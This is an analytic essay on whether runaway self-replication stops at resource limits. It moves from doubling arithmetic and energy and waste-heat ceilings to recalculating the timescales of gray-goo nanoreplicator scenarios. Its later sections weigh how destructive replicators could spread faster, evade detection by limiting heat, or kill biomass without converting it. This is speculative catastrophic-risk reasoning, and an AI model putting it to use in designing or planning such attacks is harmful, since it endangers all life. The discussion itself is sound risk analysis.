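# Does runaway self-replication stop at resource limits, and what does it leave behind?

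## The claim and the arithmetic of exponential copying

A *replicator* is anything that makes working copies of itself from inputs, such as a cell, a computer program, a software emulation of a human brain, or a set of factories that can together build every machine they contain. Each copy can make more copies, so the population grows exponentially until something eventually gets in the way. One fairly reassuring argument holds that a runaway of replicators must be short because it uses up its own inputs, and that what it built then becomes the base of a more ordinary economy. Part of this argument is arithmetic, but the rest depends on facts about particular inputs and machines, which are much harder to settle.

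In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build things atom by atom, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagines a replicator of a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies also copy themselves, so the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours and reaches 2^36, a little over 68 billion. In less than a day, Drexler adds, the copies would weigh a ton. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote this thought experiment at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying hardware.

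The figures are correct. A replicator of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so its copies would reach a ton after about 65 doublings, or eighteen hours. At the same pace, they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day. The bottle would run out of raw material long before then.

The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large, here a thousand seconds. The *limiting input* is the one that runs short first. If the replicator needs a trace of some metal and the bottle holds very little of it, growth stops when the metal runs out, however much carbon is left. The *carrying capacity* is the largest population that the available inputs can sustain.

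### Counting doublings

Write N₀ for the number of replicators at the start and T for the doubling time. After a time t the number is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Turned round, the formula gives the number of doublings between the starting population and any limit L:

doublings to the limit = log₂(L / N₀)

Multiply by T and the result is the time left. The logarithm grows very slowly, as a few cases show:

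| Limit, as a multiple of the start | Doublings | Time if T is 1,000 seconds | Time if T is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10 | 2.8 hours | 10 years |
| One million | 20 | 5.5 hours | 20 years |
| One billion | 30 | 8.3 hours | 30 years |
| One trillion | 40 | 11 hours | 40 years |

Raising the limit a thousandfold allows about ten more doublings, whatever the starting population. The physicist Albert Bartlett illustrated this in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) with bacteria that divide once a minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and 3% full at 11:55, when the limit still seems distant. Finding three more empty bottles would quadruple the total space but add only two minutes of growth. Bartlett had in mind a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, whose writer said population growth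 was no problem because the valley still had fifteen times as much open land as developed land. At that ratio, four doublings of the developed area would fill the valley, which corresponds to 11:56 in the bottle.

The argument that runaways are short doesn't depend on knowing the limit accurately. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the end by ten doublings, which is less than three hours if each doubling takes a thousand seconds.

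By the same arithmetic, nearly all the machinery left behind was built shortly before the boom ended. If nothing wears out, half of the final population dates from the last doubling, and 99.9% dates from the last ten.

The time to reach a ceiling also depends on the doubling time, T, which the logarithm does not reduce. Bartlett's rule of thumb is that the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, suggest that artificial intelligence could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. By Bartlett's rule, the doubling time would fall from 23 years to under five, and the wait before any given ceiling would shrink in the same proportion. The mathematics therefore establishes that growth reaches a ceiling in few doublings, but how soon that happens depends on how fast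 real replicators copy.

The doubling time T may not be constant, either. Freitas and Merkle point to artificial chemical replicators whose growth rate rises only with the square root of their concentration. Such a population grows roughly as the square of elapsed time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, even with plenty of raw material left.

### Four kinds of limit

Inputs can run short in different ways, and the differences matter for what comes after the boom.

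A *finite stock*, such as an ore body or the chemicals in a bottle, is not replenished. When replicators have used it up they stop multiplying, and if it was their fuel they also stop running. Burnt fuel is lost as a source of energy, but materials can be recovered. Drexler illustrates this with a bottle of salt water, in answer to the writer Jeremy Rifkin, who had claimed that matter, once jumbled, is lost for good. Suppose you shake salt and water together in a closed bottle with two basins, drain the mixture into one basin, and put that side in the sun and the other in the shade. The water evaporates, leaving the salt behind, and condenses on the cool side. Only energy has entered the bottle, and only heat has left it. Atoms in worn-out machines are likewise available to the next machine, given energy to separate them.

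A *finite flow*, such as sunlight, arrives at a fixed rate regardless of how many replicators use it. It limits how many can run at once but doesn't force them to stop by any particular time, so a population that reaches this limit can in principle stay there.

Waste heat also limits growth. All the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed only so much heat at a tolerable temperature. Drexler concludes that this puts a firm limit on industry on Earth. The limit applies however plentiful energy is, so a new power source would not remove it.

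The last limit is a *maximum speed of spread*. On a surface, a unit with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put a copy, so only units at the edge can keep copying. Freitas and Merkle give a formula, from work by Taneja and Walsh, for one layout of square units. After n rounds of copying, there are 2n² − 6n + 8 units. That gives 8 after three rounds and 16 after four, the same as doubling. After five rounds there are 28 units, compared with 32 from doubling, and after twenty there are 688, compared with about a million. Starting colonies at many well-separated places postpones the slowdown until the colonies fill the gaps between them.

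Replicators spreading outwards through space at speed V stay within an expanding sphere. If sites have density d, the replicators can have reached at most (4/3)πd(Vt)³ of them after time t. Faster manufacture cannot raise this cubic limit. Each doubling then takes about a quarter of the time already elapsed. After a thousand years of expansion the next doubling takes some 260 years, and after ten thousand years it takes 2,600. Growth can continue indefinitely, but it is no longer explosive. Drexler grants that opening space would break the limits of the Earth, but he still thinks Thomas Malthus, the eighteenth-century clergyman who argued that population outruns food, was "essentially right", because exponential growth outruns cubic growth just as it outruns linear growth. He estimates that unchecked population growth would overrun the available resources in one or two thousand years at most,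 even with space travel.

### Levelling off, or crashing

The simple formula has growth running at full speed into the limit. Ecologists usually model a gentler approach with the logistic equation, in which K is the carrying capacity and R is the growth rate when resources are abundant (R = 0.69/T):

dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. As N nears K, the bracket and growth both shrink towards zero, which produces an S-shaped curve. A population that starts at 1% of capacity reaches half of capacity after 6.6 doubling times, about when purely exponential growth would have reached full capacity. It then slows, taking another 6.6 doubling times to reach 99%.

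A bacterial culture roughly follows the logistic curve if someone keeps replacing old broth with fresh. In a sealed flask, it levels off for a while and then dies back because the broth isn't replenished. The logistic curve assumes that the population doesn't change the carrying capacity and that crowding slows reproduction immediately. If the population depletes the source of its food, or crowding slows reproduction only after a delay, the population can overshoot the capacity and collapse.

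The standard illustration is a herd of reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the United States Coast Guard released 24 females and five males in August 1944. The biologist David Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, put the herd at 1,350 in the summer of 1957 and 6,000 in the summer of 1963, nearly eight doublings in nineteen years. Almost all the reindeer died the following winter, and in 1966 Klein counted 42. They had almost eliminated lichen from their winter diet, and in 1963 adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957 and adult males 43% less. Klein concluded that food supply had regulated the population in interaction with climate, though people who retell the story tend to leave out the climate.

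The reindeer crash on St Matthew Island probably shouldn't be used as an example of a population outgrowing its food. *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (Miller, Barry and Calvert, 2005) re-examined Klein's counts and found little sign of a herd at its limit. Klein had reported a fall in births from 75 calves per hundred cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but the figure of 75 seems to come from the wrong sample, a small one of 219 animals, and the full 1957 estimate is also 60. The herd was still growing by 28% a year. Although the animals were lighter in 1963, they weighed about as much as reindeer on the mainland. Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that starvation through overcrowding would have caused a decline over several years, whereas the herd lost 99% of its animals in a single winter of exceptional snow. Their strongest comparison is with caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian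 Arctic, which lost 83% of their number in the winter of 1996–97 from a density of 0.03 per square kilometre, compared with about 18 on St Matthew before its crash.

Klein later worked with climate scientists and came to a view somewhere in between. According to *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute, they found that the storms had cut the animals off from food that was already depleted. Miller and his colleagues also accept that the lichen was nearly gone and that the herd's prospects were poor.

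So the case is weaker evidence for automatic overshoot than its fame suggests. It does show that a population can go from its fastest growth to near extinction without a plateau, and that something other than the limiting resource can end the boom. All but one of the survivors were female, and by the 1980s no reindeer remained. The lichens that grew back were mostly kinds that reindeer like less than the ones they had eaten.

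Unlike reindeer, machines can be designed to stop replicating before resources run out. Freitas and Merkle describe studies from 1980 in which each replicator builds a fixed number of copies, over a fixed number of generations, and then switches to making useful products. Growth ends at the cutoff the designers chose, and the whole population is available for other work.

### The argument in five premises

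The argument for a short runaway and an ordinary sequel can now be set out in steps:

1. Copying needs inputs.
2. Accessible inputs are finite.
3. Exponential growth reaches any finite limit in few doublings, so the fast phase is short.
4. What the replicators built outlasts the fast phase.
5. The later economy is built on it.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is safe for the universe as a whole, within any given time, if nothing travels faster than light. It is much less safe for a particular economy, because technique determines which inputs are accessible. Malthus went wrong here because he did not foresee the better farm equipment, crops and fertilisers that let food production keep pace with population. Drexler defends Malthus on the fundamentals but complains about people who believe in "snug limits". He reports that Mihajlo Mesarovic, who had modelled the world's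 coming century, told a seminar in 1981 that his model allowed for no breakthrough on the scale of the computer or the petroleum industry. A single jump in accessible inputs, even a large one, allows only a few more doublings. But while limits keep rising as fast as the population, the third premise gives no end date, and only the ultimate physical limits can set one.

The third premise also treats a count of doublings as if it were a length of time. Forty doublings take half a day for Drexler's replicators but forty years for factories that double once a year. Whether either is "short" depends on what it is compared with. The physicist Tom Murphy, in an article in UC San Diego Today, calls the period of unrestrained growth in energy use short compared with the lifetime of a civilisation. That may well be true, but such a period could still outlast everyone now alive.

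The formula does not support premises four and five. A population that levels off on a steady flow of resources leaves all its machines in working order. One that uses up a fixed stock may leave machines with nothing to run on, and one that crashes may leave its environment poorer. Even intact machines, such as sixty-eight billion replicators in an empty bottle, are useful only if they can do something besides copy themselves.

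People who hold the rival view can accept all five premises and still argue that a short runaway can have a large effect. Its scale, its irreversibility or the head start it gives to whoever begins first may matter far more than its duration. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler warned that escaped replicators tough enough to feed on almost anything could destroy the biosphere in days.

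## How many doublings the Earth and the Sun allow

Every replicator needs energy, and physicists know fairly well how much of it there is, so energy is a good test of the premises that accessible inputs are finite and that exponential growth reaches the limit in few doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith work through five physical limits on the growth of energy use. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand for energy keeps growing, and Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain from moving industry into space. That is a reason to check their numbers, but most hold up.

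They start from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), or a steady 20 trillion watts. If demand grows at a constant rate r, the time to reach a limit is

t = k / r

For the simplest limits, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use. Dividing k by 0.69 gives the number of doublings. The table below applies their values of k to growth of 3% a year, which is about the recent rate for electricity, and 15% a year, which is their figure for growth in AI's electricity demand over the last five years.

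| Limit | Doublings from today | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel on Earth, including deuterium | 29 to 32 | 680 | 147 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 14 | 333 | 67 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 13 | 303 | 61 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 51 to 58 | 1,343 | 237 |

Fusion reactors might one day burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium holds about 24 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. If energy use grew 3% a year, those fuels would last 115 years. Adding deuterium would extend that to 680 years, only about six times as long.

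On Earth, heat and sunlight limit growth long before fuel does. At 15% growth, energy use in the final year before the deuterium runs out would be about 2.4 trillion exajoules. To radiate that much heat into space, the Earth would have to reach about 7,000 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun, so nobody could burn the deuterium that fast here. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, supply nonetheless keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200.

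The 15% column applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Even if AI used 1.5% of all energy, its use would have to double six times to match today's total, which would take 28 years at that rate. The column's estimate of 67 years until the oceans boil should therefore be at least 95 years.

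For replicators, the number of doublings is more useful than either column of years, because people disagree about the growth rate. Energy use can double 13 times before it equals all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and 44 times before it equals everything the Sun gives off. At 3% growth, energy use doubles every 23 years, so reaching these limits takes 300 years and about 1,000 years. It would take 13 years and 44 years if energy use doubled every year, or 13 months and a little under four years if it doubled every month. The premise that the fast phase is short is clearly right for monthly doubling, but most people wouldn't call the 1,000 years at 3% growth short.

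### Waste heat binds first

Nachtrieb and Smith put the heat limit at the boiling point of water. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before that. A formula from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, makes it possible to say how long before:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming and T₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature without waste heat, 288 kelvin. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The formula has a fourth root because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

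Today's energy use gives a Q of about 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much, so waste heat hardly matters yet to the climate as a whole. But after only six doublings of energy use, waste heat would match today's greenhouse heating. Solving the formula for Q shows that one degree of warming takes 3.3 watts per square metre, or 53,000 exajoules a year. The table gives the same calculation for larger amounts of warming, assuming that the energy comes from fusion or some other source that adds heat to the planet.

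| Warming | Energy use, times today's | Doublings | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 85 | 6.4 | 148 | 30 |
| 3 °C | 256 | 8.0 | 185 | 37 |
| 12 °C | 1,070 | 10.1 | 233 | 47 |
| 42 °C | 4,400 | 12.1 | 280 | 56 |
| 85 °C (boiling point) | 11,000 | 13.4 | 310 | 62 |

Balbi and Lingam use 12 °C of warming as a threshold because earlier research on heat stress suggests it could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. At around 42 °C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water. The boiling point comes one doubling sooner here than in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation because theirs starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases.

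An economy of replicators running on fusion could double six to eight times on Earth before it warmed the planet by one to three degrees. If it doubled every year, that would take less than a decade. Machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill people, so this limit protects people only if someone enforces it.

The real limits are probably somewhat tighter, because the formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam tested it on the waste heat that an earlier study projected for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the study's climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But even if the formula understated warming by a factor of three, the limits would come only 1.6 doublings sooner.

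Solar power adds less heat than fusion. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway, and turning it into electricity first only delays that. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected back into space and that the panel absorbs instead. If P is the power collected and B is the fraction of light that the panels reflect, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the extra heat is

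extra heat = P × (A − B) / (1 − B)

Perfectly black panels (B = 0) add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect, whereas fusion adds all of its power as heat. An economy running on such panels could use 3.3 times as much energy as one running on fusion for the same warming, which allows 1.7 more doublings. Where the ground is already as dark as the panels, they add no heat.

That comparison assumes perfectly efficient panels. A black panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity has to absorb five joules for every joule it delivers, so it adds 1.5 joules of heat per joule of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5, so solar still adds less heat, but by a smaller margin. Using the full 13 doublings of sunlight would mean covering the whole Earth with perfect black panels, which would warm it by about 27 °C, even leaving aside the metals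 and land they would need. Beaming power down from panels in orbit wouldn't avoid the warming, because it brings in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

### Past the Sun, growth turns cubic

To capture the Sun's whole output, a civilisation would need a swarm of collectors around it, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. To get more energy than that, the civilisation would need other stars.

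The stars within reach fill a sphere, so for the energy supply to grow at a rate r a year, the radius has to grow at a third of that rate. To keep up the same percentage growth, the edge has to move faster as the sphere gets bigger, and it reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3/r light years. That is 100 light years at 3% growth and 20 light years at 15%. After that the edge can't speed up, so the energy supply can grow only with the cube of time, not exponentially.

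A civilisation that grows faster is smaller when it reaches this limit. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, one growing at 3% would be using the output of about 16,000 Suns at that point, compared with about 130 Suns for one growing at 15%.

Their formula assumes that stars are spread evenly through space, which is reasonable for slow growth but not for a runaway. For an economy that doubles every year, the critical radius is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. For one that doubles every month, it is about a third of a light year, and no other star is that close. So for anything that doubles in a year or less, exponential growth in energy use ends by the time it takes all of the Sun's output, after at most 44 doublings.

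### Can people move the limits?

The main objection to calculations like these is that people keep moving the limits, which is also why Malthus was wrong. They switch to different inputs, use less of each one per task, or expand into new places. Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that growth must end, but he acknowledges that Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill also expected it to, because they took land to be the ultimate resource and did not foresee fossil fuels.

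The best reply is to count how many doublings each move adds, as with Bartlett's extra bottles. Deuterium provides by far the largest increase of any substitute on the list, multiplying the fuel supply by 24 million, which allows between 24 and 25 doublings. Most of those doublings are unusable on Earth, as the temperatures above show.

Efficiency adds far fewer doublings, at least for familiar machines. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Tripling the efficiency of lamps would add 1.6 doublings, and perfecting motors would add a fraction of one. Computing has much more room to improve, although software and chips have their own limits. In their speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note that computers give off orders of magnitude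 more heat than the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Each order of magnitude of improvement would add 3.3 doublings.

Space offers the most doublings. Going from the sunlight that Earth intercepts to the Sun's whole output multiplies the energy supply by 2.2 billion, or 31 doublings. Using that energy in space also avoids the Earth's heat limit, but the machines would still have to get rid of their heat. Zhu and Zhu warn against treating space as a perfect heat sink, since without air or water to carry heat away, all of it has to leave as radiation. A data centre using a gigawatt would need about a square kilometre of radiator at room temperature, even with both sides facing empty space.

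This list may be missing some inventions, but any new one can be put through the same arithmetic. That reply seems decisive for a fast runaway. If energy use doubles every month, going from all the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output takes two years and seven months. At 3% growth a year it takes about seven centuries, and nobody can say what people will have invented by then. The arithmetic therefore shows that growth must end, but gives very little indication of when slow growth would end.

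Slow growth also seems unlikely to stay exponential for long enough to test the calculations above. Murphy notes that growth in energy use seems to have been slowing for fifty years. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) sets out ten scenarios for human civilisation a thousand years from now. Energy use is still growing in only four of them, and at close to 1% a year in only one. The scenarios are imagined, though internally consistent, so they aren't evidence about what will happen. But they do show that constant growth, which the calculations require, is an assumption.

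Electricity prices could also slow growth well before physical limits do. Nachtrieb and Smith expect that if electricity supply fell behind demand, electricity would become more expensive, AI services would become less profitable, and companies would build fewer data centres. The fast phase would then end before most of the 13 doublings had happened.

### Growth in value

The limits so far have all been on energy, but economists measure growth in value, and a smaller or lighter product can be worth more than the one it replaces. Cato Unbound's *How Markets Create Value* (2021) makes this point against people who treat economics as physics. It accepts that the planet has a finite number of atoms but argues that growth depends on what things are worth. It cites the economist Thomas Sowell's observation that cavemen had the same natural resources as we have.

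An economy could keep growing in value after its energy use levelled off only if it got more and more value out of each joule. The world economy already does this to some extent. By Murphy's figures, energy use has grown by about 2% a year while the energy needed per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, so output has grown by roughly 3% a year.

Murphy doesn't think the economy can keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy at that point, and their output stays constant while the whole economy grows tenfold per century. Their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could afford to buy them all and raise the price.

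That last step is weak. Everyone has to eat, yet farming makes up only about 1% of the American economy, and nobody has cornered the market in food. Admittedly, food became cheap while farmers could still grow more of it, and Murphy assumes a fixed supply. But people stop bidding for food when they have enough. His argument works better for energy in an economy of replicators, where another machine could always use it. Competition between the machines would keep energy expensive, so it would keep taking a large share of spending.

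If the physical share can't fall below some minimum, value can also double only a limited number of times. Murphy illustrates this by capping the non-physical share at 75%, a figure he admits is arbitrary. The physical share then falls from a half to a quarter, which allows the economy to double once. A cap of 99% would allow between five and six doublings. At present growth rates, those doublings would take a century or two after energy use has levelled off.

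Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), tries to set a limit without assuming anything about shares. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it will be about 3 × 10^70 times as large. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The same limit allows at most about 250 years of growth if the economy doubles every year, and about 20 years if it doubles every month.

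His ceiling of 234 doublings is very generous, since the Sun's output allows only 44. All hundred billion stars in the galaxy would add about 37 more, if they were all like the Sun. The remaining doublings, more than 150, would require value per joule to rise by a factor of around 10^46.

Some readers replied that this was still possible, because creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material. Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up post, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He asks the reader to imagine the best second of their life and to suppose, implausibly, that it is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy, each having a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that total value in 9,150 years. (He puts the number of seconds in a year at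 3 × 10^8, which is ten times too many, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 120 years.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky concedes that his thought experiment isn't a proof, and it depends heavily on what "growth" means. He takes 2% growth to mean 2% more of whatever is really valuable about the world's output. Official statistics instead compare each year's goods with the previous year's at market prices, and a chain of such comparisons could in principle keep rising without anyone's life becoming astronomically better. Someone with twice another person's income doesn't usually have a life twice as good. The thought experiment doesn't rule out continued growth in the statistical sense, but it seems very hard to rebut if growth has Karnofsky's meaning. Slower growth would delay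 the problem, since the same 234 doublings take about 82,000 years at 0.2% a year.

Karnofsky thinks that anyone who understood what makes experiences valuable, and how to arrange matter to produce them, would probably do so quickly and get close to the limit, rather than increasing value by 2% a year until it reached a ceiling. Value would then go through a short runaway of its own before levelling off. He offers this as a guess, and nobody has calculated a limit on value the way physicists can for sunlight.

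## Self-replicating nanomachines and the limit set by waste heat

*Gray goo* is the popular name for a disaster in which microscopic self-copying machines escape and turn living things into more machines. In 1986, Drexler warned of artificial "bacteria" that could blow about like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days, and artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones even if their leaves worked no better than solar cells. He said such replicators could spread too fast to stop "if we make no preparation", but he did not predict that any of this would happen. He also did not expect the replicators to be gray or gooey, and used the name as a reminder that something able to wipe out all life might still be less interesting than crabgrass.

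Drexler doesn't explain in his warning where the figure of "days" comes from. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how long "global ecophagy" would take. This is his term for gray goo and means roughly "eating the environment". Freitas worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and he concluded that people would have time to detect an outbreak and stop it. That conclusion is doubtful, but the calculation is useful because he considers each possible limit separately.

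### From one replicator to the whole biosphere

Freitas first considers what the machines could use as building material and fuel. Ordinary rock is a poor source of both, since it is only 0.03% carbon and holds very little usable energy. Nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre, whereas natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt. Living matter could provide both, since it is about 23% carbon and burns. Freitas puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, which contains enough carbon for about 1.15 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators, the carrying capacity in this case.

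Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has two mechanical arms of 4 million atoms each, a simple computer and a body. It contains about 70 million atoms, a fourteenth as many as Drexler's replicator, and has a mass of 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. Each arm could place about a million atoms or small molecules a second, so he estimates that the replicator would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut the time to one second, but they would run hot and make more mistakes, and he thinks one second is probably unachievable.

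Going from one replicator to the carrying capacity takes 109 doublings, or about three hours. Freitas gets two hours because in his formula each new part starts working before the copy is finished. He then considers what could slow this growth.

Sulphur is the chemical element in shortest supply. It makes up 4–8% of the nanomachine designs that Freitas examined but only 0.2% of the human body, which he uses as a stand-in for all life. He treats the shortage as a delay that could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or about five days instead of three hours. The shortage would also limit the number of replicators, because the sulphur in living things would run out two or three doublings before the carbon did. Neither effect is large, and replicators could get more sulphur from soil or use a design that needs less.

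Distance is a bigger obstacle, at least for a laboratory accident, which would start at a single site. Machines this small would travel at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres a second, so they would need about a month to reach the other side of the world. An attacker with aircraft could use any number of release sites. With a hundred evenly spaced sites, the time falls to three days, and with a million, to 40 minutes.

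### The heat limit

Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would give off about 100 megajoules of heat, if the designers made no special effort to save energy. That is about five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. A kilogram of replicators that copies itself every 100 seconds would therefore give off a million watts.

The Earth can shed this heat only by getting hotter. Freitas's formula for the heat that replicators can give off at a surface temperature T is

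P = 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17 watts

The first term is what the Earth radiates at that temperature and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. Without any replicators, the two balance at 281 kelvin. (The real average is 288 kelvin, but Freitas leaves out greenhouse gases.)

In his main example he lets the temperature rise to 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. The replicators can then give off 5.2 × 10^16 watts, about 2,600 times as much power as people use today. At a million watts per kilogram, they reach this limit when they weigh 5 × 10^10 kilograms, or 50 million tonnes. Ignoring the time needed to spread, a single replicator would multiply to that mass in about 95 doublings, or 2.6 hours. That is only 0.001% of the mass of living things.

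After that, the total heat can't increase, so the replicators can add only a fixed mass each second. Growth becomes linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculates that the replicators need about 17 more doublings to weigh as much as the whole biosphere did. He estimates that the last doubling takes 10^7 seconds and all 17 together take twice that, or about seven months.

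Freitas's slower scenario allows only 4 °C of warming, which he considered close to what climate monitoring would immediately detect. The replicators can then give off only about a fifth as much heat. Freitas says consuming the biosphere would take about 20 months, but his formula gives that time for the last doubling alone. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase should take twice as long, or just over three years.

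Freitas also makes a larger error in the other direction. The figure of 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished replicator, but he multiplies it by the mass of the entire biosphere and assigns all the resulting heat to the last doubling. Only 23% of the biosphere can become replicators, and only half of those are built in the last doubling. His result is about 5 × 10^23 joules, five times what he says burning the whole biosphere would release. Replicators powered only by biomass can't produce more heat than burning that biomass would. They could use sunlight as well, but most of that energy would have warmed the Earth anyway.

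The table compares two estimates of how long the heat-limited phase lasts. One uses Freitas's method, and the other counts heat only from as many replicators as the available carbon allows.

| Surface temperature | Warming in Freitas's model | Freitas's method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K | 4 °C | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 300 K | 19 °C | 7 months | 26 days |
| 320 K | 39 °C | 3 months | 11 days |
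| 373 K (boiling point) | 92 °C | 3 weeks | 3.6 days |

Heat still ends exponential growth when the replicators weigh 50 million tonnes at 300 kelvin. But the time left after that is much shorter than Freitas thought.

### Would the replicators hold back?

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) objected that the 20-month scenario makes sense only if the goal is to avoid detection. He joked that people would notice the loss of New York before four degrees of warming. Freitas does describe limiting the temperature rise as the best strategy for keeping replicators hidden.

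This objection still holds. Once people have noticed the replicators, staying cool no longer helps them, and an accidental runaway would have no strategy. The limit is the temperature at which the machines fail or their food becomes unusable. Freitas suggests that this might be the boiling point of water, because replicators would then lose access to chemistry in solution. By the corrected figures, replicators running that hot could finish in under four days if they started from enough places, so Drexler's estimate of "days" may have been about right.

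Finney also questioned the 100 megajoules. Anyone designing stealthy machines would try to save energy, and plants already use only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. He pointed out that at 10 megajoules, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Each tenfold saving in energy makes the heat-limited phase ten times shorter and adds less than six minutes of growth at full speed. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules is possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas argued that early machines would waste energy, especially if they had to digest every kind of living tissue. That seems reasonable for early machines, but it makes 100 megajoules a guess about immature technology, and a better design could need less.

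Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that replicators could also carry heat away from the leading edge to places where they had already consumed everything. He didn't analyse this, but judging by Freitas's figures, it could matter. The energy in the biosphere is enough to heat the biomass and the machines consuming it by about 5,000 °C. The same energy would warm the whole atmosphere by only about 20 °C, or the oceans and land by about a hundredth of a degree. So the difficulty is moving the heat quickly enough, and nobody has worked out how much machinery that would take.

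### Killing takes less energy than converting

McCluskey's strongest point is that replicators could destroy living matter without converting it. They could cut it into pieces too small to live and leave most of the chemistry for later. He imagines a replicator that converts 10% of the local biomass into copies and stores the other 90% in a "stomach". It would produce about a tenth as much heat per kilogram destroyed, so destruction could spread about ten times faster. He doubts that this is even the most dangerous strategy.

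Freitas's own paper supports him. In a section on deliberate attacks, Freitas calculates what mass of machines could kill a person by drilling through tissue. Killing in one second would take about 0.06% of the body's mass. The required share falls with the square root of the time allowed, so 0.001%, or less than a gram in a 70-kilogram person, would be enough to kill in a little over an hour.

It is also the share of the biosphere that the replicators make up when heat ends their exponential growth. The comparison is crude because it assumes that the machines are already inside their victims and carry their own fuel, and because a tree may be much harder to kill than a person. But it shows that replicators designed to kill might not need the heat-limited phase, so the heat limit gives much less protection against killing than against conversion.

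The warming itself would also do a lot of damage. In Freitas's seven-month scenario, Earth warms by 19 °C, well past Balbi and Lingam's 12 °C threshold for mammals.

### Detection is not defence

Freitas concludes that all his scenarios allow early detection, and he proposes infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots. Both critics reply that detecting a threat doesn't stop it. McCluskey gives AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of problems that early detection doesn't solve.

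Freitas gives three reasons to expect the defenders to win: they can put machines in place beforehand, their machines don't have to copy themselves, and wrecking a complicated machine is easier than building one. The last reason is true, but Finney noticed that people usually give it as a reason to expect the goo to win, because living things are complicated too.

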